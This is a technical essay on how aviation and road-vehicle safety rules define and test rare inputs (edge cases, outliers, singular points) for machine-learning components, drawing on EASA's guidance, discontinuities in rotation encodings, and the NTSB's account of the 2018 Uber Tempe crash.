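| Inliers | Detect and remove | Correct units and erroneous values (DM-04) |
| Novelties | Detect and manage | Analyse; possibly extend the ODD |
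| Outliers | Define, so that the system can detect and manage them | Keep, cap or remove in the data set (DM-04) |
| Singular points | Not listed | Test stability (LM-12) and robustness (LM-13) |
| OOD data | Not listed | Test robustness (LM-13) |

The omission of singular points is odd, because an applicant must find them before it can test them. Omitting OOD data matters less, because objective DA-02 separately lists detecting OOD inputs among the component's operational requirements.

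To "manage" a novelty might mean adding a parameter, narrowing the domain or accepting the risk, and EASA does not say which. Under a related objective, DA-07, experts in the aircraft system and in the learned component review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. This review is probably the best chance of finding a missing parameter before the system enters service, since an engineer who knows aircraft performance would likely ask about air temperature.

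### Cleaning the data: objective DM-04

Objective DM-04 requires applicants to define and document how they prepare collected data for training. EASA's examples include converting units, filling in missing values and dealing with outliers. Developers may keep, cap or sometimes remove outliers, depending on the effect on the data quality requirements. Kaakai and colleagues are stricter and exclude all outliers from the training data.

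Capping replaces a value beyond a limit with the limit. If a takeoff recorded at Mach 0.45 is capped to fit a domain that ends at Mach 0.4, its speed becomes Mach 0.4, but the record keeps the control value that was right for Mach 0.45. The model then learns a wrong response for a speed inside its domain, and the outlier has in effect become an inlier. Capping many such records also concentrates data at Mach 0.4, so a developer who then measures rarity may conclude that the limit is well covered.

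Removing the record avoids both problems if it really is an outlier in EASA's sense. Statisticians also use "outlier" for a value far from the rest of the data, and such a value may be well inside the ODD. In the airline example, the mean starting altitude is about 650 ft and the standard deviation is about 2,800 ft. A common cleaning rule deletes every value more than three standard deviations from the mean. It would delete every takeoff from the airport at 13,000 ft, although these make up one takeoff in 20 and are part of the intended function.

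EASA's guidance on data accuracy lists errors from removing "presupposed outliers" among those that applicants should identify. EASA also expects applicants to check that the data still meets its quality requirements after every transformation. For outliers, this means comparing each record with the ODD before deleting it and keeping a copy of what they delete.

### Stability: objective LM-12

Once developers have trained the model, objective LM-12 requires them to verify its stability across the whole ODD. A model *f* is stable if small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. EASA expresses this as

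‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < δ ⇒ ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ < ε,

where *x* and *x*′ are two inputs, δ limits the difference between them and ε limits the difference between the outputs. If an altitude sensor fluctuates by up to 20 ft, δ could be 20 ft, and ε would be the largest resulting change in the control value that the aircraft can tolerate. Applicants choose these levels in advance and document them. The perturbations have to be representative of the ODD.

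A stable model can still be inaccurate. For example, a runway detector that draws the same box on every image is perfectly stable but nearly useless. Developers therefore also need the performance tests, which compare the model's outputs with the correct ones.

EASA specifies that the stability tests cover nominal cases as well as edge cases, corner cases and singular points. A model might respond smoothly at sea level, where its training data include thousands of takeoffs, and erratically around 7,500 ft, where they include only a handful. Tests on a random sample of flights would mostly cover conditions where the model responds smoothly.

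### Robustness: objective LM-13

Objective LM-13 concerns adverse conditions and again includes singular points, edge cases and corner cases inside the ODD. EASA gives snow and fog as examples for computer vision. Whether these are rare depends on the airline. Snow is an edge case for a fleet in Singapore but ordinary in winter for one in northern Norway. If both airlines used the same detector, its manufacturer would have to decide which airline's distribution to use, or test the detector in snow regardless of how often snow occurs.

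Applicants add two more sets of tests, one for OOD cases and one for adversarial cases. Adversarial cases do not follow from any requirement but may still disturb the component. Someone might project an image onto a runway, for example, so that a landing system warns the pilot of an object that is not there.

EASA does not set a single pass criterion for these tests. Its definition of robustness suggests that the model should still answer correctly, but withholding the answer may be safer when an OOD input is outside the ODD. The applicant has to specify which of these counts as success for each test.

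Mathematical proof could replace some of the testing. EASA considers formal methods promising, though so far limited to local evaluations. A solver can sometimes prove that changing a particular input by up to δ moves the output by no more than ε, but the proof covers only inputs within δ of that one. If each proof covered a box a tenth as wide as the range of every parameter, a domain with two parameters would take 100 proofs, and one with 14 parameters would take 10¹⁴.

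The same solvers can search for inputs that make the model fail. Developers may then add these inputs to the data and retrain, which should make the model more robust. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a disappointing test can invalidate the test set, so the developers may need a new, independent one. This is difficult for rare cases, because a team with 30 real examples of an edge case cannot use all of them to diagnose one version of the model and still have independent examples for testing the next.

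Engineers convert the trained model into a form that runs on the aircraft's hardware. This conversion can slightly change the model's numerical results, so under EASA's objectives IMP-09 and IMP-10, engineers repeat the stability and robustness tests on the converted version.

### Robustness cases for air-data sensors

The EASA research project NADIR shows how engineers choose such tests in practice. It concerns monitors for the sensors that measure air pressure, altitude and airflow angle. The monitors should detect when several sensors fail at once but their readings still agree, a fault that a simple comparison between sensors would miss. The monitors may use machine learning or conventional flight equations.

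Goupil (2026), in *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems*, describes flights on which the air data sensors are working properly and a monitor must not report a fault. They include flights near or in a stall, in sustained sideslip, and in air much warmer or colder than the standard atmosphere. In the last case, the altitude from satellite navigation can differ considerably from the altitude derived from air pressure, and a monitor that did not account for temperature could wrongly report this difference as a fault.

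Engineers also simulate abrupt manoeuvres and strong winds. For example, the wind rises to 90 knots over 190 seconds, or to 180 knots over 760 seconds. Four other wind profiles come from real incidents, including one in which a few seconds of rising and sinking air in a cloud injured cabin crew. In another test, engineers falsify the recorded position of a spoiler, a panel on the wing, to check whether a wrong input from elsewhere causes a false alarm.

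Goupil does not use EASA's category names, though many of these flights would be edge or corner cases. The last test is a long, steady cruise, the most common condition in airline service. It checks that the monitor's internal values do not slowly drift or get stuck at a limit. A search for rare conditions would not have produced this test, because the difficulty comes from the length of the flight.

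The list of cases is not exhaustive, which Goupil attributes to the huge number of possible combinations and the limited duration of the project. More flights could be added for particular designs, but there is no numerical rule for deciding when the set is large enough.

### When to stop

EASA comes closest to such a rule in a note to DA-03, under which "stop criteria could be established" from performance requirements for the model or the learned component. The note is about characterising the ODD, a process in which developers repeatedly add parameters and adjust ranges. It gives no criterion for when they have collected enough data. It also makes the stop criteria optional and gives no figure for a score, the number of rounds or the quantity of data.

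Good performance is weak evidence that the parameter list is complete. If a missing parameter matters on one flight in 1,000 and raises the model's error on those flights from 2% to 20%, the average error rises from 2% to only 2.018%. A team with a limit of 3% would stop without discovering the missing parameter.

Developers can also reach a performance target by shrinking the domain. If a detector fails in fog, they can exclude fog and meet the target without improving the model. A performance criterion is therefore more informative if the team fixes the domain's minimum size beforehand.

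The Concept Paper does contain a formula that relates the amount of data to performance. Objective LM-04 requires a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on the training data and the error in operation. One such bound uses the VC dimension *d*, a measure of how complex a family of models is. With *n* independent training examples, the gap is smaller than

√[(*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

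with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the accepted chance of being wrong. For *d* = 1,000, a million examples and δ = 1%, the bound is about 0.087, so the error rate in operation could be almost nine percentage points higher than in training. Reducing this to one point would take about 124 million examples, and large neural networks can have a far higher *d*.

EASA concludes that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. It points to bounds from a large test set as an alternative, like the one for the helicopter weight model. Both kinds concern the average error, so neither can show that a team has enough edge cases. To judge completeness, EASA suggests counting the data points in each cell of the ODD, but it lets the applicant decide how many are required.

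### Changes since 2024

EASA has begun to turn the Concept Paper into rules. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on the paper's second issue, so the 2024 definitions are the starting point. The plan has four parts: a general framework that responds to the EU's AI Act, guidance on complying with it, and two rounds of changes to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

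On 10 November 2025, the agency published the first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the consultation lasted three months and covered data-driven systems that assist people or work with them as a team. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the first proposal also encourages controlled experiments with AI where the risk is lower.

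EASA published the proposed third issue of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. Its wider scope includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Unusual inputs are harder to handle in such cases, because the system cannot rely on a pilot to take over when it withholds an answer.

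Neither the announcement nor EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 mentions a stopping criterion or any change to the definitions of edge cases, corner cases or outliers. Applicants still need to compare the full proposals with the 2024 wording, since a short summary could easily omit a changed definition.

Both documents are proposals. EASA's overview for a September 2026 conference lists them among its recent work, along with research projects, but includes no final opinion or decision. That same month, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific areas of aviation.

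### The industry standard

Under DA-03, EASA expects industry standards to supply the method for defining ODD parameters. The main candidate, ED-324/ARP6983 from the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, is late. In August 2025, the committee was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A document with supporting information and another with use cases should follow in mid-2027.

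SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a standard for equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and for air traffic management systems. The standard applies only to supervised learning, where developers supply the correct answers, and only to models that stop learning before they enter service. The committee plans to add other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

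The draft also limits how serious a failure may be. Aviation engineers assign development assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Applicants can use the standard only up to level C, or the corresponding levels for air traffic systems. Because the worst consequence of a failure sets the level, a component that could cause a catastrophe only in a very rare situation might still be too critical for the standard, no matter how well it performs on nominal data.

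The presentation does not mention edge cases, corner cases or the other data categories. It describes safety in machine learning largely as a matter of performance against set thresholds, and says the draft could still change. The first round of voting at SAE alone drew about 1,800 comments.

Kaakai, lead author of the boundary-based scheme, co-chairs the EUROCAE group. If the finished standard follows that scheme while EASA keeps its own definitions, an applicant could meet one without meeting the other. A test report that lists all edge cases as covered might then include Mach 0 but omit the airfield at 7,500 ft.

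## Orientation from camera images: singular points

A singular point comes from the mathematics of the task or from the way developers chose to express the answer in numbers, so the input may be common, correct and well inside every range of the ODD. A test plan that includes both Mach 0 and the airfield at 7,500 ft can therefore still miss one. Kaakai and colleagues have no category for singular points, and many would count as nominal data under their scheme.

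EASA's definition of a singular point is very broad, because a missing derivative is enough. It covers a jump in a compass heading, a division by zero and a slight kink in a graph, which are not equally dangerous. Objectives LM-12 and LM-13 call for tests at singular points but give no method for finding them.

### A jump at north

Suppose a model estimates an aircraft's heading from a camera image as one number between 0 and 360. Headings of 359° and 1° are 2° apart, and the images look almost the same, but the numbers differ by 358 and their average is 180, which is due south.

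Training can push the model towards that average. Suppose the two images are so similar that the model gives the same output for both, and that training minimises the squared error. An output of 0 is within 1° of both headings but has a mean squared error of (359² + 1²)/2 = 64,441. The error is only 179² = 32,041 for an output of 180, which points the wrong way. *On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning* (2024) warns that such false errors make a network keep retraining towards worse values.

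Developers can change the cost function to measure the error around the circle, so that 359° and 1° count as 2° apart. This removes the false penalty but not the jump. Neural networks are typically continuous, so their output cannot jump when the input changes gradually. *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Xiang and Li, 2020) proves that any continuous model that outputs a heading as one number is exactly 180° wrong for at least one heading.

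When the aircraft turns through a full circle, its true heading rises from 0° to 360°, but the model's output ends where it began because the last image is the same as the first. The output minus the true heading has therefore fallen by 360° without a jump, so it must have passed through an odd multiple of 180°, such as 180° or −180°. At that moment, the model's output was the opposite of the true heading.

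More data therefore cannot remove the problem, though it can make it hard to see in the average error. Suppose that a model is perfect for headings from 1° to 359°, and that its output runs back from 359° to 1° through all the values in between over the remaining 2° around north. Its error in that gap averages 90°. If headings are evenly spread, only one image in 180 falls in the gap, and the average error over all images is 0.5°. More training images near north might narrow the gap to 0.1° and lower the average to 0.025°, but the largest error would still be 180°.

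Real headings are unevenly spread. Runway 36 at any airport points roughly towards magnetic north, so an aircraft landing on it would be in or near the gap for the whole approach. Counting from −180° to 180° would only move the jump to south, where it would affect landings on runway 18.

### Two numbers instead of one

The jump disappears if the model outputs the sine and cosine of the heading. A heading of 359° becomes (−0.0175, 0.9998) and one of 1° becomes (0.0175, 0.9998). These pairs are only 0.035 apart, and their average, (0, 0.9998), corresponds to a heading of 0°. During a full turn, the pair moves once around a circle. Ordinary software can then convert the pair back into an angle, so the displayed number still changes from 359 to 1, correctly, as the aircraft turns through north.

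The conversion also has a singular point at (0, 0), which corresponds to no direction. A model might output a pair close to this if it cannot tell north from south, since the average of the two is (0, 0). Unlike the false 180, this failure is easy to detect, because the sine and cosine of any angle form a pair of length 1. The component can withhold its answer when the length is much smaller.

A better encoding does not help if the image is ambiguous. Xiang and Li prove this for symmetric three-dimensional objects. An unmarked runway seen from directly above is a simple example, because it looks the same after half a turn. When the aircraft has turned from north to south, the image is the same as at the start but the correct heading is the opposite, so no continuous model can be right throughout the turn. If the system needs only the line the runway lies along, developers can encode the sine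 and cosine of twice the angle, which are the same for opposite directions. Otherwise, the system needs another input, such as a compass, to distinguish the two directions.

### Orientation in three dimensions

A camera can also tilt and roll. Engineers often describe its orientation by three Euler angles, such as heading, pitch and roll. The heading has the same jump as before, and another singularity, called gimbal lock, occurs where the pitch is 90° up or down. For a camera that points straight down, a heading of 30° with no roll is the same orientation as a heading of 20° with 10° of roll. An airliner should never reach that pitch, but a survey drone's camera normally points straight down.

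Quaternions avoid gimbal lock by using four numbers. For a turn by an angle α around some axis, the first is cos(α/2) and the other three are the direction of the axis multiplied by sin(α/2). But each orientation has two quaternions, one the negative of the other, so developers need a rule for choosing between them. If they keep the first number positive, turns of 179° and 181° around the vertical axis become (0.0087, 0, 0, 1.0000) and (0.0087, 0, 0, −1.0000). The average is (0.0087, 0, 0, 0), which represents no turn and is about 180° wrong. *PosePlaner* (2026), a paper on estimating camera positions, avoids quaternions because a network near such a sign change has to average two conflicting targets.

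*On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) shows that every encoding of three-dimensional orientation with four or fewer numbers has a discontinuity. Five numbers are enough to avoid this, but the paper's best results overall came from six, which give the directions of two of the camera's three axes. To recover the orientation, software scales the first direction to length 1, removes any part of the second that points along the first, and scales what remains to length 1. The third axis is perpendicular to both.

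| Encoding | Numbers | Singular points |
|---|---|---|
| Euler angles | 3 | Jump in heading; gimbal lock at a pitch of ±90° |
| Rotation vector (axis multiplied by angle) | 3 | Jump at turns of 180° |
| Quaternion | 4 | Jump at turns of 180° |
| Two axes | 6 | No jump; decoding fails if the two directions are parallel or one has zero length |

Zhou and colleagues first tested the encodings on a task with no images. A small network converted an orientation from a 3 × 3 matrix into one of the encodings, and a fixed formula converted the result back. The input contained all the information needed, so any large error came from the difficulty of fitting the encoding. On 100,000 random orientations, the error with the five- and six-number encodings never exceeded 2°. With Euler angles, quaternions and a separate axis and angle, the mean error was about 6 to 14 times as high, and although most errors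 were below 25°, some reached 180°.

The second experiment was closer to a perception task. The network compared two sets of points on the surface of an aeroplane and estimated the rotation between them. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 2,290 aeroplane shapes and tested it on 400 others. About 95% of the errors were below 5° when the network represented the rotation with six numbers, whereas about 10% were above 25° when it used Euler angles.

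### More recent comparisons

The six-number encoding became popular, but more recent results do not support using it everywhere. In *Training Without Orthogonalization, Inference With SVD*, Choy (2026) argues for predicting all nine entries of the rotation matrix and finding the nearest valid rotation only after training. Applying this step during training can multiply the weight corrections by a very large factor when the predicted matrix is far from a rotation. This is also a singular point, though it affects learning and not the finished encoding. Choy also proves that the six-number decoding sends unequal training signals to the two axes.

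Zhou and colleagues had found that nine numbers did worse than six. They used a different method to turn the predicted matrix into a rotation, but in a comparison that Choy cites, changing the method reduced the error by less than 2%, so the method probably does not explain the whole disagreement. The network may also matter, since in *Predicting build orientation for SLM dental parts* (2026) nine numbers did better than six on one network and worse on another, although some of the results come from a single training run.

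For robot arms, *SLA* (2026) reports the lowest success rate of four encodings for the six-number encoding. Across 50 tasks, the robots succeeded 62.9% of the time with six numbers, 65.5% with Euler angles, 74.3% with quaternions and 79.2% with rotation vectors. The model predicts changes in orientation, which are probably small from one step to the next and therefore far from the jump at 180°. All four versions calculate these changes by combining rotations rather than by simple subtraction, which would record a turn from 359° to 1° as −358°.

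A discontinuity is therefore harmless if it lies far enough outside the ODD. *Revisiting Euler-Angle Regression with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), for example, restricts the middle angle so that gimbal lock stays out of range. A landing system could similarly measure heading relative to the runway instead of north. On a straight approach, the value then stays near zero, far from the jump at 180°, where the aircraft would be flying away from the runway. But if the manufacturer later extends the ODD to include the turns before the approach, the jump may fall inside it, even with the same encoding.

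For systems that must cover every orientation, Xiang and Li propose training several models with jumps in different places and a classifier that chooses between them. Two models are enough for a compass heading, but quaternions need four.

### When the answer is undefined

In collision avoidance, the quantity itself can have a singular point. A simple estimate of the time to closest approach divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed, the rate at which that distance shrinks. For aircraft 6 km apart, the estimate is 30 seconds at a closing speed of 200 m/s, 6,000 seconds at 1 m/s, and undefined at zero. If they are moving apart at 1 m/s, it is −6,000 seconds.

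Small sensor errors have large effects when the closing speed is near zero. An error of 0.5 m/s changes the time estimate by less than a tenth of a second at a closing speed of 200 m/s, but at 1 m/s it reduces the estimate from 6,000 to 4,000 seconds. Closing speeds near zero are common because aircraft often follow one another along a route at about the same speed.

Developers can cap the estimate at, say, 120 seconds and use the same value for aircraft that are not closing. At a distance of 6 km, every closing speed below 50 m/s then gives 120 seconds, which removes the jump. But the cap can hide danger at short range. Suppose two aircraft pass 1 km apart with a relative speed of 200 m/s. An eighth of a second before the closest approach, the distance is shrinking at only 5 m/s, so the formula gives 200 seconds, which the cap reduces to 120. The system therefore has to consider the distance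 as well as the time.

### Kinks in the model

The cap leaves a kink at 50 m/s, where the graph bends but does not jump. Many neural networks have a large number of such kinks. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of these networks, outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. It has no derivative at zero, so zero is a singular point under EASA's definition.

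These kinks are usually harmless, because a small change in the input still causes only a small change in the output. The network in the first experiment by Zhou and colleagues used a variant of ReLU with the same kind of kink and stayed within 2° when the encoding was continuous. A large network has too many kinks to test individually, so it makes more sense to limit how fast the output can change anywhere in the ODD.

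Kinks can matter if another system uses the output's rate of change. For example, an autopilot might calculate the descent rate from a model's height estimates. If the slope of the model's response rises from 1 to 1.5 at a kink, the calculated descent rate suddenly increases by half, even though the height estimate itself does not jump.

### Finding and testing singular points

Developers can find many singular points before they collect any images by working out where a denominator or a vector's length becomes zero in the formulas for the labels, inputs and outputs. They should also look for physical states that can be encoded in more than one way, such as an angle recorded as either 0° or 360°, and for objects that look the same from different directions.

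A numerical check can catch jumps that this analysis missed. Zhou and colleagues traced full turns around each of the three axes and plotted the encoded values, which form a closed loop if the encoding is continuous. They also approached suspected points from both sides and compared the limits. Developers then need to work out which operating conditions correspond to each singular point. For example, a test planner needs to know that heading 0° corresponds to runway 36.

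Random testing is inefficient here. If the faulty gap at north is 0.1° wide and headings are evenly spread, a test set of 10,000 images will contain about three from the gap. A simulator can instead render images from 355° to 5° in steps of 0.01°, which puts about ten of roughly 1,000 images in the gap. The steps must be narrower than the gap, so developers should repeat the test with smaller steps wherever the output changes quickly.

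The test should report the largest error as well as the average, and measure each error the short way around the circle. With plain subtraction, an output of 359.9° for a true heading of 0.1° would count as an error of 359.8° instead of 0.2°. If the model's output really passes through south when the true heading crosses north, the developers need to change the encoding, move the jump outside the ODD or use another function near north.

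## The 2018 Tempe collision: rare combinations and unforeseen situations on the road

Developers can find many singular points by studying formulas, but no formula lists everything people might do on a public road. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car, a Volvo SUV modified by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Two months later, Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) reported that the car's radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) had detected her about six seconds before the impact.

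The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber allowed the system to drive on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. That evening the road was dry, the street lights were on and the car was travelling at just under 45 mph. It was inside its ODD, as road-vehicle engineers use the term. Herzberg was crossing 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

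### The last six seconds

Uber's system classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class, such as driving along a lane, and from the object's earlier positions (its tracking history). Whenever the class changed, the system ignored the earlier positions and predicted a path as if the object had just appeared.

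| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
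| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about 3.6 metres in 2.6 seconds, the time between the first lidar detection of Herzberg and the system's first classification of her as a bicycle. A straight line through her positions during that time would have pointed towards the car's lane. The system had those positions but kept restarting its track of her, and it could not estimate her speed from a single position.

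At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system treated the pedestrian as a stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency for the first time. Even then, it apparently predicted a bicycle travelling along the car's lane rather than a person crossing it.

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still use their observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only if it continuously detected them and classified them as pedestrians.

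### The delay in braking

Uber had limited the system's deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 m/s² per second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the system held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and had introduced it to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when suppression began.

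After that second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the point of collision and needed roughly 40 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. If the system had braked immediately within those limits, the car would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph, because the deceleration would have built up so slowly. After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact, and let deceleration build up four times as fast. With all three changes, the car would still have hit her at a little over 20 mph, so the system had to recognise the danger earlier to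 avoid the collision reliably.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track with a moving dummy and a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

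### Human supervision

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to act in an emergency. She had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip and looked down towards it for 34% of the time that the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

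The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to react. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and a driver who began full braking within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped short of Herzberg. The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

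Uber had made operator inattention more likely. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, but the company then gave both jobs to one operator so that it could run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It also had no safety division, no manager responsible solely for safety and no formal safety plan. The NTSB attributed these weaknesses to an inadequate safety culture.

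A human backup is particularly unreliable for rare inputs. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are infrequent. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and each uneventful trip would have given her more reason to expect another.

### How road-vehicle standards define the situation

Whether the crossing was an edge case depends on the standard. *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), the fifth version of a vocabulary for automated vehicles from the British standards body BSI, defines an edge case as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value" in a scenario. It defines a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more values, which can each be common. Mist with a strong crosswind at an airport could therefore be a corner case under BSI's definition, although it is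 not one under EASA's.

A note to BSI's edge-case entry describes a corner case more narrowly, as a combination of values that are each rare. BSI does not treat notes as part of its formal definitions, so the broader definition takes precedence.

BSI has also changed its definition of an edge case. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) records that the first version, from January 2020, required extreme or rare conditions to challenge the system's capabilities. Five months later, BSI removed the requirement that the conditions challenge the system, but still required them to be rare. The current version is the sixth, BSI's *Connected and Automated Mobility (CAM). Vocabulary* (2025), so a test report that uses these terms should state which version it follows.

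DIN SAE SPEC 91381, *Terms and Definitions Related to Testing of Automated Vehicle Technologies* (DIN, 2019), is a German-American vocabulary that takes the approach BSI abandoned. The publisher's page still lists the original edition as current. Kalisvaart (2021) quotes its definitions in *Topics to be addressed for edge cases*, a collection of notes from a European workshop. In an edge case, the extreme value or "even the very presence" of one or more parameters challenges the system. In a corner case, the system can handle each value separately, but together they form a rare condition that challenges it.

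*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. "Rare" generally means that the situation will occur often enough in a full-sized fleet to cause a problem, but that the developers have not accounted for it in the design or requirements. Once they identify and handle it, it is no longer an edge case. A corner case is a combination of normal operating parameters, such as an icy road, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway.

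Kalisvaart associates this view with UL 4600, a standard that Koopman helped to write. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition. Developers who follow the standard write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe for a particular use. Even if the standard had existed in 2018, it would not have fitted Uber's tests well, because its scope, as described in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that the vehicle drives without human supervision.

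More recently, Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, has proposed a definition based on training data. Anything missing or under-represented in that data is an edge case, including common objects that the developers happened not to record. The Tempe situation is classified differently under each approach:

| Basis of the definition | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rare value or combination | Corner case, edge case or neither | Depends on how developers choose the parameters and measure rarity |
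| Challenge to the system | Edge case | A pedestrian away from a crosswalk was enough to challenge it |
| Rarity and a need for design attention | Corner case; doubtful as an edge case | The conditions were individually normal, and operators had met similar pedestrians before |
| Too little training data | Edge case if the data contained few such scenes | Depends on the contents of the data set |
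| Limit of the domain's range | Edge case | The car was travelling close to its 45 mph limit |

The last row applies Kaakai and colleagues' boundary-based definition for aviation, with a small tolerance. The definition gives the right label for an irrelevant reason, since 45 mph was the speed limit and an ordinary speed on that road. An aviation engineer might also call the crossing a novelty if a more complete ODD would have excluded it.

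### Rarity, parameters and the particular system

The result in the table's first row depends on which parameters developers use to describe the same scene. If "type of road user" is one parameter, "person pushing a bicycle" may be a rare value, which would make the situation an edge case. If developers record the person, the bicycle, the darkness and the distance from a crosswalk separately, each value may be common and only the combination rare.

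The evidence on rarity is also mixed. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so an event that occurred on one trip in 1,000 would have happened about 50 times. The NTSB writes in one passage that operators "routinely" encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and in another that they "occasionally" did. The city counted 66 pedestrians near the site in one day, compared with average traffic of 16,800 vehicles in the northbound lanes alone. The NTSB suspects that a nearby concert raised the pedestrian count. Police records listed no injured pedestrians there in ten years. A developer would conclude that the hazard was very rare from the injury records, but not from the operators' accounts.

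Defining edge cases by the challenge they pose avoids having to measure rarity, but whether a situation counts as an edge case then depends on the system. Uber's later software may handle the same crossing easily, and the crossing would then no longer be an edge case under the DIN SAE definition. Participants in Kalisvaart's workshop asked for "universal" edge cases because a situation that one vehicle model cannot handle may be easy for another. Regulators could use a universal list to compare manufacturers, but it would miss failures peculiar to one design, such as the loss of tracking history in Uber's system.

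The same notes quote a United Nations draft that uses a separate term, "critical scenario", which does not depend on rarity. It means a scenario in which the system must perform an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a potential collision or make it less severe, or must react to a system failure. Tempe fits that definition however often people cross there. But the term describes how urgent a situation has become, and an earlier, gentler response might have kept this one from becoming critical.

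### Known and unknown hazards: ISO 21448

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It worked as designed, and the result was still dangerous. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with malfunctions, so it does not cover this kind of hazard well. ISO 21448 addresses such hazards under the term "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). *Introducing Edge Cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021) summarises the preliminary 2019 version, which defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. ISO published the full standard in 2022, four years after the crash.

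ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. For a known hazardous scenario, they can improve the system, restrict where it operates or add a safeguard, and then test whether the risk is acceptable. To find unknown hazardous scenarios, they use analysis, simulation and road tests. Finding a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2 but doesn't make the car safer. It moves to area 1 only after the developers have dealt with the hazard. Some unknown hazards will remain, so the standard also calls for validation targets to limit the residual risk.

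A triggering condition is a specific condition in a scenario that initiates a system reaction which contributes to hazardous behaviour. A condition also counts if it leaves the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse. It causes harm only in combination with a weakness in the system. ISO 21448 distinguishes between insufficient specification, where the requirements are wrong or incomplete, and insufficient performance, where a component cannot do what it should.

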